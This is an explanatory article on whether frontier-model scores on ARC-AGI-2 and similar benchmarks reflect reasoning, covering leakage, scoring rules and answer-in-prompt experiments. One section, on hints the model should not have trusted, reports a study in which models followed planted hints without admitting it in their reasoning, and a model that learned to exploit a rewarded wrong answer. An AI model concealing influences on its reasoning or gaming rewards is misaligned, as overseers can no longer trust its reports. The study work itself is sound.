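# How reliable are benchmark results for frontier AI models? Leaked answers, adversarial prompts and ARC-AGI-2

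## What does a benchmark score measure, and how is ARC-AGI-2 scored?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Each question or task is called an item, and a model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, is a benchmark of grid puzzles designed to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve a new kind of problem without practice. In May 2025 the best models solved about 3% of the puzzles. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had scored 95%.

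Despite these high scores, researchers keep finding simple questions that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) answer wrongly, in some experiments even when the prompt contains the solution. Neither the scores nor the failures alone can establish whether the models have general reasoning ability, because drawing that conclusion from puzzle results requires many further assumptions.

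### From a score to a claim about reasoning

A benchmark score of 95% shows only that a model answered 95% of the items correctly on one occasion, in one test set-up. Concluding from this that the model reasons well in general requires five inferences, and each needs an assumption.

1. *The model would score about the same again.* This assumes that the run was typical, and that a second run or a slightly different prompt would not move the result much.
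2. *It would do as well on new items of the same kind.* This assumes that the items are a fair sample and that there was no contamination, which is the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in the model's training data.
3. *It reached its answers by the intended rule*, the one that the puzzle's author meant the solver to find. This assumes that the model did not use a shortcut, some other feature or rule that happens to give the right output on the test.
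4. *It has the ability that the items were meant to test.* This assumes that finding the rule takes that ability, and that a solver cannot get there by, say, trying millions of candidates.
5. *The ability carries over to other material*, from coloured grids to a contract or a medical history. This assumes that the reasoning in grid puzzles is much the same as the reasoning that those other tasks need.

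Running the test a second time is enough to check whether the first score was typical. It is far harder to find out whether grid puzzles measure reasoning in general, and a higher score doesn't help answer that question.

Psychologists have long had to measure qualities they can't observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety. They call such a quality a construct, and a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the construct its makers say it measures. Validity depends on who takes the test. For example, a written arithmetic test also measures reading ability when the pupils read badly. Similarly, a puzzle that requires reasoning from a person might require something else from a machine that can check thousands of candidate answers in the time a person needs to check one.

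The first version, ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, had this problem. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes its successor, lists what went wrong. The best single entry in the 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but a later analysis of all the entries found that 49% of the puzzles were each solved by at least one team. Most of these solutions came from brute-force program search, in which a computer generates many small programs and keeps those that reproduce the examples. A high score on that half of the test could therefore reflect computing power as easily as reasoning. The organisers also used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four competitions and gave out about 10,000 scores on them, each of which provided a slight hint about their contents.

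A test-taker's competence is having an ability, and performance is showing it on a given occasion. An accountant who adds up a column wrongly late at night can still add, and a pupil who guesses the right answer to a multiple-choice question may not know how to work it out. A benchmark records a model's performance, but claims that the model can or cannot reason are about its competence. Inferring competence from a score requires ruling out slips and lucky guesses.

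### An ARC puzzle on the screen and in the prompt

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each task starts with demonstration pairs, typically two to five, each with an input grid and its correct output grid. The solver must infer the rule that turns inputs into outputs, then apply it to a new input and produce the whole output grid. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. The tasks require no language and no knowledge of the world beyond what Chollet calls core knowledge (that objects persist, how to count small numbers, and simple geometry).

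*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) uses the public task e3721c99 as its example of a hard puzzle. The input contains a legend, made up of a few coloured blocks with different numbers of holes, and a scatter of gray shapes that also have holes. In the output, each gray shape takes the colour of the legend block with the same number of holes, and gray shapes with no match disappear. Most people who look at the demonstration pairs for a minute or two will probably see the rule.

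Chollet and colleagues use this task to illustrate what they call in-context symbol definition. The coloured blocks are symbols whose meaning is defined only within the puzzle, so a solver cannot look it up or remember it. Some other ARC-AGI-2 tasks apply several rules at once, such as cropping the picture to a frame, rescaling the coloured objects and fitting each into the hole of the same shape. Some require a chain of steps in which the place of each object depends on where the previous one went. In others, a cue such as the colour of an outline determines how the rule applies.

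A person sees all this as a picture. To the benchmark a cell is just one of ten values, and the colours are a way of displaying them; a language model ordinarily receives the values themselves, as rows of digits. Here is an invented miniature in the manner of e3721c99, with 0 for the background, 2 for red and 5 for gray:

```
2 2 2 0 0 0 0 0 0
2 0 2 0 0 5 5 5 5
2 2 2 0 0 5 0 0 5
0 0 0 0 0 5 5 5 5
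```

The red block on the left is the legend and has one hole. The gray shape on the right also has one hole, though it is two cells wide, so every gray cell (5) should become red (2). A person sees the hole at once. In the text version, the hole is a patch of zeros surrounded by 5s on several lines, and the model has to find it in a sequence of characters. Each grid in the test pair that Favole and colleagues show has 900 cells. Part of the difficulty for a model may therefore be reading the grid, which people do with almost no effort and which the puzzle's author did not intend to test.

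### The scoring rules and the test sets

The official scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in April 2024. Some of its donations come from AI laboratories whose models it tests, but its testing policy gives sponsors no access to the hidden puzzles and no influence over results. Under that policy, ARC Prize gives a model the task and the model returns an answer grid. The model has no tools, so it cannot write and run code to check its answer. ARC Prize also uses no elaborate harness (the software that sets a model's prompt, tools, memory and number of attempts). Each published score comes from a single run.

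An answer counts only if every cell in the grid is correct (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*). The solver gets two attempts at each test grid. This rule is called pass@2, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Some tasks have more than one test grid, and published scores suggest that these tasks can earn part of a point, because 90.4% of 120 tasks is about 108.5, which is not a whole number.

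Exact-match scoring is severe on large grids. Suppose a model has found the intended rule of a 30-by-30 puzzle but gets one cell in a thousand wrong, at random. It gets all 900 cells right with probability 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 41%, and two independent attempts raise its chance of a perfect grid to about 65%. The model can therefore fail the puzzle despite having the competence to solve it. Exact-match scoring can also give full marks to a model that hasn't found the intended rule. If the gray shapes with more holes also happened to be the larger ones, a model that coloured them by size would produce a perfect grid.

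ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page describes 1,000 public training tasks of very mixed difficulty and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the public evaluation set, which includes task e3721c99, so a model may well have been trained on it. The semi-private set is unpublished, but ARC Prize has to send its tasks to companies' models through their interfaces to score them. It requires the companies to keep none of the data and acknowledges that some leakage over time is possible. ARC Prize doesn't send the private set to any outside company. It uses that set for the final ranking of a yearly competition in which entries run offline with limited computing power.

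The scores that ARC Prize publishes for commercial frontier models come from the semi-private set. On the private set, the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% at about $0.20 a task, according to ARC Prize (2025). The competition entries are far smaller systems with far smaller budgets, so the gap between that figure and 90% should not be taken as a sign of leakage. The designers matched the sets for difficulty, and the average accuracy of human testers differs between them by no more than one percentage point.

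### What people score

The foundation's leaderboard has listed human performance on ARC-AGI-2 as 100%, while other accounts give 60%. The two numbers measure different things.

Between November 2024 and May 2025, Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, who received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each task they solved. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. The 100% figure therefore means that somebody could solve each task, though no single person need have solved them all. The 98% figure for ARC-AGI-1 was one person's score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, says that two people took the original hidden tasks and scored 97% and 98%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a task passed the screening once two people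 had solved any one of its test grids. Its author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the semi-private set.

Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page and Vahdati and colleagues both put the average individual's score at 60%. The benchmark's own paper has somewhat higher figures. On the tasks that survived selection, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by task. Including the discarded candidates, the rate was 62%. GPT-6 Astra's 95% is well above all of these, but a patient person with more time would presumably do better than the human figures suggest. The researchers counted any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, the median attempt took 2.3 minutes, and the average participant tried only about 33 test grids.

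In these sessions, participants' success had no clear statistical relationship with their occupation or their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles. Chollet and colleagues infer that the tasks draw on general problem-solving rather than specialized knowledge. This is fair evidence about people, though it relies on what participants reported about themselves, and it doesn't show what the same tasks measure in a language model.

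### From 3% to 95%

Most of the rise happened within sixteen months. In the table below, the 2025 figures come from Chollet and colleagues and from the foundation's review of that year's results. The summer 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's score table. The February score comes from Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement, and the latest score from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

| Date | System | Score | Who measured it |
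|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting (OpenAI) | 3.0% | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | ARC Prize |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 84.6% | ARC Prize |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.2% | ARC Prize |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 92.5% | ARC Prize |
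| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.4% | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.0% | OpenAI |

The last row needs more caution than the others because OpenAI ran its own models and reported the best score at any level of reasoning effort. Its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models match ARC Prize's to the decimal, so they all probably refer to the same set of tasks. Even so, the difference between 92.5% and 95.0% is only three puzzles out of 120. The record may also have been broken since. thezvi's weekly newsletter *AI #197* calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* mentions two more new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

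Reports that frontier models score close to zero on ARC-AGI-2 date from 2025. They were accurate then, and Chollet and colleagues regarded any score under 5% as little better than noise. Some later claims became outdated almost as quickly. In early 2026 Vahdati and colleagues found that systems of every type scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and they interpreted this as a fundamental limit on combining rules. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The argument has therefore lost its force for the strongest models, where it matters most, but weaker models still show a wide gap. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

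Vahdati and colleagues could not tell whether the score gains they surveyed came from better reasoning, contamination or tuning to the benchmark. They noted that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%. A score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because each could produce the same correct grids.

In March 2026 the foundation released a successor, ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the fixed grids with small interactive games whose goals and rules the player must discover by acting. GPT-6 Astra already does well on it, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the benchmark's organisers do not accept even a near-perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence.

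## Do models use a correct answer that is already in the prompt?

To help explain a model's score, researchers can run an answer-in-prompt test. They put the correct answer, or the rule that produces it, into the prompt and check whether the model uses it. If the model still fails, finding the solution was not its only difficulty.

Whether a model uses a correct answer depends largely on what the prompt supplies. If the prompt gives the final answer, such as a finished output grid, the model only has to copy it. If it gives a rule or an algorithm, the model still has to carry it out, perhaps over hundreds of steps. If it gives a hint that could be wrong, such as a suggested answer, the model has to decide whether to rely on it, and ignoring it may be sensible.

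Nobody appears to have published the simplest test for ARC-AGI-2, which would give a current frontier model a task with the correct output grid, state that the grid is correct, and count how often the model returns it. The claim that models fail even when the answer is in the prompt therefore rests on scattered examples from contest mathematics, a single ARC puzzle, a game with disks, and systems built to score well on ARC rather than to study this question. Many of the models date from 2025, and some were small even for that time, so their failures do not show how GPT-6 Astra or its contemporaries would perform.

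### A correct solution pasted into the model's reasoning

The most direct experiment with final answers is in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025). It used problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students that sets 30 problems a year. The experiment tested three open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before giving a final answer. Two were versions of Llama (70 billion parameters) and Qwen (7 billion) trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1, and the third was DeepScaleR (1.5 billion).

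The researchers first let each model attempt a problem in the ordinary way and kept its chain of thought. They cut the chain into separate thoughts wherever the model had written "Wait" or "Alternatively", the words with which these models tend to begin a new line of attack. Then they went back to each cut in turn, discarded everything after it, and pasted in the true solution with its working and its answer. In their notation the new prompt is

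P_t = R[:t] ⊕ V ⊕ Y

where R[:t] is the problem and the model's reasoning up to thought t, V is a short connecting phrase, Y is the true solution, and ⊕ means joining the texts end to end. The connecting phrase was "Okay, so" at the very start and "Alternatively," everywhere else, so that the solution would read as if the model had written it. The model then carried on from that point without further instructions.

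All the models often wrote at length after the correct solution was inserted, questioning it and sometimes dropping it for a wrong one, although a model that recognised the solution would be expected to finish soon afterwards. On one problem, DeepScaleR almost always ended with a wrong answer, wherever the researchers had inserted the right one. On the last problem of the contest's second paper, no model arrived at the correct answer with any confidence. In one chain of thought, the model accepted it nearly 3,000 tokens later (a token is a word or a piece of a word), citing lack of time and writing, "I think the initial calculation of 315 might be correct". The behaviour varied a lot by problem. The Llama model accepted the solution within 2,000 tokens on a few problems but wrote far more on the others, even when it eventually accepted the solution. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues saw a model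 settle on the inserted solution and then stay with it in only two cases.

The paper doesn't give the overall share of runs that ended in a wrong answer, so "often" is hard to quantify. Its main measure is how much text a model wrote after the insertion. This measure barely distinguishes a model that checks the solution carefully and accepts it from one that gets sidetracked and rejects it.

Nothing in the prompt indicated that the inserted solution was correct, either. Training had taught these models, directly or by imitation, to revisit their own working, and "Alternatively" is the word they use to introduce an idea they may soon abandon. The correct solution therefore looked like another of the model's own attempts, which makes the experiment similar to giving a hint of unknown reliability. A good mathematician would still have noticed that the solution was right, but these models often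 did not. The experiment did not test whether they would have ignored a solution marked as the official answer.

### A correct rule for one ARC puzzle

The closest ARC-AGI-2 example to a supplied solution is a test on task e3721c99, the puzzle of the gray shapes with holes. In *Building an ARC-2 Solver*, Ray (2026) put the correct rule in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it: find each gray object, count its holes, look up the colour in the legend and apply it. Ray tried six models and reported results under five conditions for the one that did best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

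| What the model received along with the rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Grids as text | Wrong on almost every object; the few successes were shapes without holes |
| Grids as an image | 0% similarity to the correct grid |
| Text and image | Correct on the demonstration pairs, but miscounted holes and blurred the edges of shapes on the test grid |
| Text and a larger image with gridlines and numbered rows and columns | Better, still with errors |
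| The same, plus an instruction to describe the plan in words first | 92.4% similarity |

The best result, 92.4% similarity, would still score zero under ARC's exact-match rule. Ray does not define similarity, but if it is the share of matching cells, about 68 cells in a 900-cell grid would be wrong. The figure may also overstate the model's accuracy, because much of the grid is unchanged background, which simply copying the input would match. The model's verbal plans are more informative. They contained merged shapes and wrong hole counts, and the grids it then drew largely followed them. Ray concludes that the model misread the picture and then applied the right rule to the wrong objects.

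Ray tested one older model on one puzzle, and the informal write-up does not include the number of runs per condition. Newer models had already overtaken that model by the time the write-up appeared. Toward the end of 2025, Land ran a system built on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the public evaluation set (*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, 2026). Without being told the rule, the system solved the first test grid of e3721c99, and its models proposed at least one correct grid for the second. The models may have seen this public task in training, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's trouble with the holes still cannot be taken as a lasting limit of language models.

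### An algorithm for a game with disks

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much larger experiment that also included a supplied method. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of n disks. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is short. To move n disks, the player first moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk to its destination, then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves, M(n), is 2M(n − 1) + 1, which works out at 2ⁿ − 1, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

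The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. The researchers took 25 samples for each model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. As the puzzles grew, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Shortly before that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below the token limit.

The researchers then put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so the models only had to execute it. According to a review of the paper by Austin ML Journal Club (2025), the models still failed at about the same number of disks as before. Shojaee and colleagues list this failure to benefit from explicit algorithms among their surprising findings.

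Critics replied within days, most often objecting to the length of the required answers. thezvi complained in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* that the researchers made models write out every step and treated any failure to do so as an inability to reason, even when the model didn't have enough tokens to finish. Willison made a similar point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, noting that you can enlarge such puzzles until any model runs out of tokens.

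Lawsen (2025) quantified the objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. At about 10 tokens a move, a full list of moves for n disks takes roughly 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, so a 64,000-token limit rules out a full list for thirteen. However, the limit explains little of the failure, because nine disks need only about 5,100 tokens and Lawsen acknowledges that most models had already collapsed before nine.

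Lawsen's fallback argument is that the models chose to stop. In an independent replication, some of them described the pattern and then broke off "to avoid making this too long". Sean Goedecke, who tried the puzzle on DeepSeek-R1, similarly argues that beyond eight or nine disks the model decides there are too many steps to work through and looks for a shortcut, so the test no longer measures whether it can follow the sequence. Shojaee and colleagues also saw the models cut their reasoning short, so the dispute is over whether that counts as a failure of reasoning.

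Lawsen objected to another of the four puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, but the researchers had scored models as failing on those instances. The objection invalidates the largest River Crossing results. It doesn't affect the results for the Tower of Hanoi, which is always solvable and is the puzzle for which the models received the algorithm.

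Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves, far too many to write out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always produced a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen had money for only a few trials, however, and calls the result preliminary.

Lawsen does not discuss the supplied-algorithm test, but the programs suggest why the algorithm made so little difference. The models could already write it, so supplying it added nothing new. They lacked the ability, or the persistence, to carry out several hundred moves by hand without a mistake. Very small error rates add up over that many moves, as they do over the cells of a large grid. At 99.99% accuracy per token, a text of 10,000 tokens is error-free only about 37% of the time. Lawsen quotes this figure to make the fair objection that models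 can notice their limits and adapt. Even so, reminding a model of a method it already knows would do little to reduce its mistakes.

### A correct grid among wrong ones

Attempts to score well on ARC-AGI-2 have incidentally given more recent models a rough test of whether they use a correct answer in the prompt. Land's system had models propose up to 29 solutions for each test grid, some working from text, some from images and some by writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then judged the proposals. Each received the puzzle and all the proposed grids with the reasoning behind them, and picked the two grids it thought most likely to be right. The prompt did not say which proposals were correct, or whether any were.

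The public evaluation set has 167 test grids. At least one proposal was correct for 144 of them, and the judges' combined choice included the correct grid for 127. For the other 17, or 12% of the 144, the correct grid was in the prompt but the system submitted two wrong ones. The 144 include 36 easy grids on which the first few proposals agreed so closely that the system skipped the rest, and it got all 36 right. Excluding those, the judges missed 17 of 108, or about one in six.

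The second test grid of e3721c99 is among the 17. Land describes another of them, from task 36a08778. Its demonstration pairs show something like water running downward, and its second test grid adds walls that block the flow. Most proposals ignored the walls. A few handled them correctly, but the judges rejected those as outliers. Land thinks judges tend to favor the majority answer when the demonstration pairs don't settle the rule.

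Models do not always use a correct answer that is already in the prompt, but GPT-5.2 did so more often than not, even though the model had no independent reason to trust such answers. On task dfadab01, twelve proposals agreed on one wrong grid and eight on another, and only one proposal was right. The judges included the correct grid in their two choices. Submitting the two most common grids would have solved seven fewer test grids overall than the judges did.

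Land did not design this as a controlled test, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The proposals always appeared in the same order, which may have favoured some of them. GPT-5.2 wrote 21 of the 29 proposals in a full set, so the judges were mostly reading the same model's work and probably shared its misreadings.

*PoTRE* (2026) describes a similar system, in which several agents propose solutions and a final agent receives the candidate grids, with an instruction to test them against the demonstration pairs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the final agent solved 94 of 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, against 89 for the best single agent. With the weaker Gemini 3 Flash Preview, it solved 46, against 35. Having candidates to check evidently helped here too, but the final agent could also repair a candidate or solve the puzzle afresh, so the gain isn't purely from recognising a correct grid.

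### Sorting correct outputs from corrupted ones

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, measured more systematically how well models recognize correct outputs, though on easier puzzles than those of ARC-AGI-2. For each task in the ARC-AGI-1 training set, they had one program that generates new inputs and another that computes the correct output, so they could test a model's grasp of the rule in five ways. The model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether given input-output pairs obey it, invent a new pair, repair a corrupted pair, and work backward from an output to a possible input. They also wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, that could not have been in any model's training data.

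In the judging test, the model saw the demonstration pairs and five further pairs, and had to mark each further pair as valid or invalid. About 29% of these further pairs were correct. The rest were corrupted, and the hardest to detect contained mistakes that people had made on the same puzzles. The results show how often a model rejects a correct output and how often it accepts a plausible wrong one. Unlike Land's judges, the model never had to choose between rival outputs for the same input, because each pair had its own input.

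| Model | Rejected a correct pair, ARC-AGI-1 | Accepted a human error, ARC-AGI-1 | Rejected a correct pair, P-ARC | Accepted a human error, P-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.8% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.1% | 8.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5% | 16.4% | 22.9% | 60.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.0% | 18.5% | 12.6% | 61.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 3.7% | 31.3% | 12.5% | 70.8% |

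Every model accepted human errors more often than it rejected correct outputs, and the difference was large on the new tasks. Both rates matter, because a model that called every pair valid would never reject a correct one. MiniMax M2.5 tended to call pairs valid, and it also accepted 40% of the ARC-AGI-1 pairs that the researchers had corrupted by recolouring a patch of cells. GPT-5.4 was better at telling correct pairs from incorrect ones. On P-ARC, it caught nearly all of the machine-made corruptions and accepted 83% of the correct pairs, although it produced the correct output grid itself only 31% of the time.

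Some of the accepted errors may be defensible. Beger and colleagues note that a pair that breaks the intended rule may follow another rule that fits the few demonstration pairs equally well. They also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort to save money. Each P-ARC column is based on about 144 judgements, pooled over two runs of the same 50 tasks.

On the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the models produced the correct output grid, which is the usual ARC measure, 63–89% of the time but passed all five tests on only 21–58% of tasks. On P-ARC, no model passed all five on more than 8%. Part of the drop comes from combining five tests, since a model that passed each one 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers allow for this. GPT-5.4's pass rates on the five tests multiply to 34%, but it passed all five on 47% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks because tasks that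 are easy in one test tend to be easy in the others.

On many ARC-AGI-1 tasks in the same data, a model wrote a program that was correct on the demonstration pairs and on the original test, so it had evidently found the rule. In separate sessions on those same tasks, the five models together still got 7% of the validity judgements, 16% of the invented pairs and 10% of the backward inferences wrong. The program was not in the prompt in those sessions, so the models had to find the rule again each time. Beger and colleagues did not try supplying the program, which would have cleanly tested whether a model can use a correct rule in several ways.

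### Hints that the model should not have trusted

Researchers at Anthropic had already documented the opposite failure, in which a model adopts an answer from the prompt when it should not. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint. Some hints pointed to the right option and others to a wrong one. A hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option, or an answer placed in what looked like the question's metadata.

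In many cases, models changed their answer to the hinted option, with wrong hints as well as right ones. The researchers studied these cases mainly to test honesty, that is, whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint's influence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. These percentages cover only cases in which the model had already followed a hint, so they don't measure how often models follow hints.

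In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where the hint always pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded the model for choosing that answer. It learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts. This shows how readily training can teach a model to copy from the prompt, but not how a model without such training would behave.

One experiment found models rejecting a correct solution and the other found models accepting a wrong one, but these results may not conflict, because the experiments presented the answers very differently. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues disguised the solution as one of the model's own passing ideas, and tested models of modest size on hard problems. Chen and colleagues attributed the answer to a professor or placed it in the test's own materials, so it looked like inside information. A fair comparison would present the same solution both ways to the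 same model, and would include wrong solutions as often as right ones, so that a model could not do well by always copying the solution or always ignoring it.

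## What does it prove when a model fails with the answer in front of it?

Failures with the answer in the prompt can look like proof that a high benchmark score has little to do with reasoning. The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can reason can use a correct answer that someone supplies.
2. The model had the correct answer in its prompt and still answered wrongly.
3. So the model cannot reason.
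4. So its benchmark score does not reflect reasoning.

The first premise is false even of people. Someone who reasons well may still miscopy an answer, misread the question or have good grounds to doubt what they were told. A more plausible version is that a solver who can reason will usually use a correct answer, provided that it can read the puzzle, can copy the answer, has reason to trust the answer and understands that using it is allowed. An experimenter has to check each condition before concluding step 3. Because the revised premise says only "usually", one failure is weak evidence, and the rate of failure becomes important.

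Step 4 has a separate problem. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 puzzles unaided, then fails to use the correct answers when given them for the other 30. It may have solved the 70 by reasoning, remembering the answers from training or using a shortcut, and its failure on the other 30 is weak evidence about which.

### Copying errors and misread grids

ARC requires an exact match, so any copying error fails the puzzle. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the blogger anokas looked through the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that OpenAI's o3 had failed in December 2024. In several cases, o3 clearly had the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. A model that skipped a row while copying a supplied answer would also fail, and few people would call that a failure of reasoning.

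Copying from a picture can be much harder. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) describes a small test in which GPT-4o had to convert images of grids, at most 10 by 10, into rows of digits. It got the size right about half the time and converted none of the grids correctly. GPT-4o is long out of date, but the result is a good reason to test whether a model can copy instead of assuming it can.

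Misreading the puzzle should not stop a model from copying a finished grid, because it can reproduce rows of digits perfectly without recognizing the shapes they form. But misreading would stop the model from applying a supplied rule, and it could make the model reject a correct grid after checking it against the misread puzzle. When Ray supplied the rule for task e3721c99 and gave the grids as text, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed even on the demonstration pairs, whose correct outputs appear to have been in the same prompt.

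Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to measure how much of the difficulty comes from misreading. They had a model describe each picture in a puzzle separately, so that no description could give away the rule, and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. This raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC, a set of smaller ARC-style puzzles. They also read the reasoning behind failed answers and attributed about 80% of the failures to misreading.

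That figure is probably too high. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so if a model misread a grid and would also have missed the rule, they counted only the misreading. The models were old and worked from images, whereas official ARC scores come from text. GPT-4o still failed four-fifths of the Mini-ARC puzzles with the descriptions in the prompt. The experiment does show that a model can fail an ARC-style puzzle because it misread the grid, without getting a fair chance to reason about it.

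### Distrust of the answer and confusion about the task

Ignoring an unverified answer can be the right policy. Suppose a solver gets 70% of puzzles right on its own and receives an answer that has a 50% chance of being right. If the two answers differ and one of them is correct, the odds that it is the solver's own are 0.7 × 0.5 to 0.3 × 0.5, or 7 to 3. The solver should switch only if supplied answers are right more than 70% of the time. (This assumes that the two sources make their mistakes independently.)

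The calculation assumes that the model cannot check the supplied answer, but a model that has worked out an ARC puzzle's rule can see that the grid follows it. Distrust of the answer is therefore a good excuse for failing only if the model cannot find the rule.

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, measured how readily a model accepts a correct answer from a source of unknown reliability. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, with its extended reasoning switched off, on four-option exam questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. When Ni took the questions the model had got wrong and added one sentence in which "another participant" named the right option, the model answered 80% of them correctly. When the prompt also contained the model's own earlier reasoning and wrong answer, the same sentence corrected only 23%. Adding an explanation of why the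 option was right raised this to 71%.

Copying a letter is trivial, so trouble with copying or reading grids can't explain the corrections that failed. Ni's result also suggests another interpretation of the experiment in which Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues pasted correct solutions into a model's chain of thought. Those solutions mostly came after the model's own attempts, which make a correction less effective. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that large models were nearly perfect at identifying an unhelpful thought when asked to judge it, but struggled to recover when the same thought appeared in their own reasoning. A model might likewise recognise a correct solution when asked about it but fail to act on it in the middle of a long chain of thought.

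When a prompt contains both the instruction "solve this puzzle" and the solution, it can also be unclear whether the model should work out the answer or copy it. The model may not use the solution, just as a student might choose not to look at an answer key left on the desk during an exam. Ni's original prompt included the instruction "Think for yourself", which could discourage the model from relying on a note.

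The position of a note also changes the result. On questions it otherwise almost never missed, the model erred 22% of the time when a bare claim that a wrong option was correct came after the options, and 11% of the time when the claim came in the system message, before the question. When a persuasive false argument accompanied the claim, placing it before the question caused more errors. An experimenter who moves the supplied answer between conditions could easily mistake such effects for differences in ability.

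### Reverting to a familiar version of the problem

A model may also answer a well-known question instead of the similar one in the prompt. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses 164 items designed to provoke this error. Of these, 84 are contest-style mathematics problems with an added condition that changes the answer, and 80 are classic puzzles with a small alteration that makes the solution trivial. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the famous version. Another puzzle stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, and a model treated that statement as a typing error.

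Jang and colleagues call this second pattern Input Distrust. The model treats part of the question as a mistake and corrects it. A model could do the same with a supplied answer that contradicts a memorized solution.

To separate misreading from reverting, the researchers had another model read the start of each chain of thought and judge whether the tested model had registered the altered condition. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning registered the condition in 96% of attempts but answered only 38% of those correctly. Without extended reasoning, it registered the condition in 84% of attempts and answered 74% of those correctly. Misreading can't explain that difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't show the same pattern, scoring about 66% in both modes.

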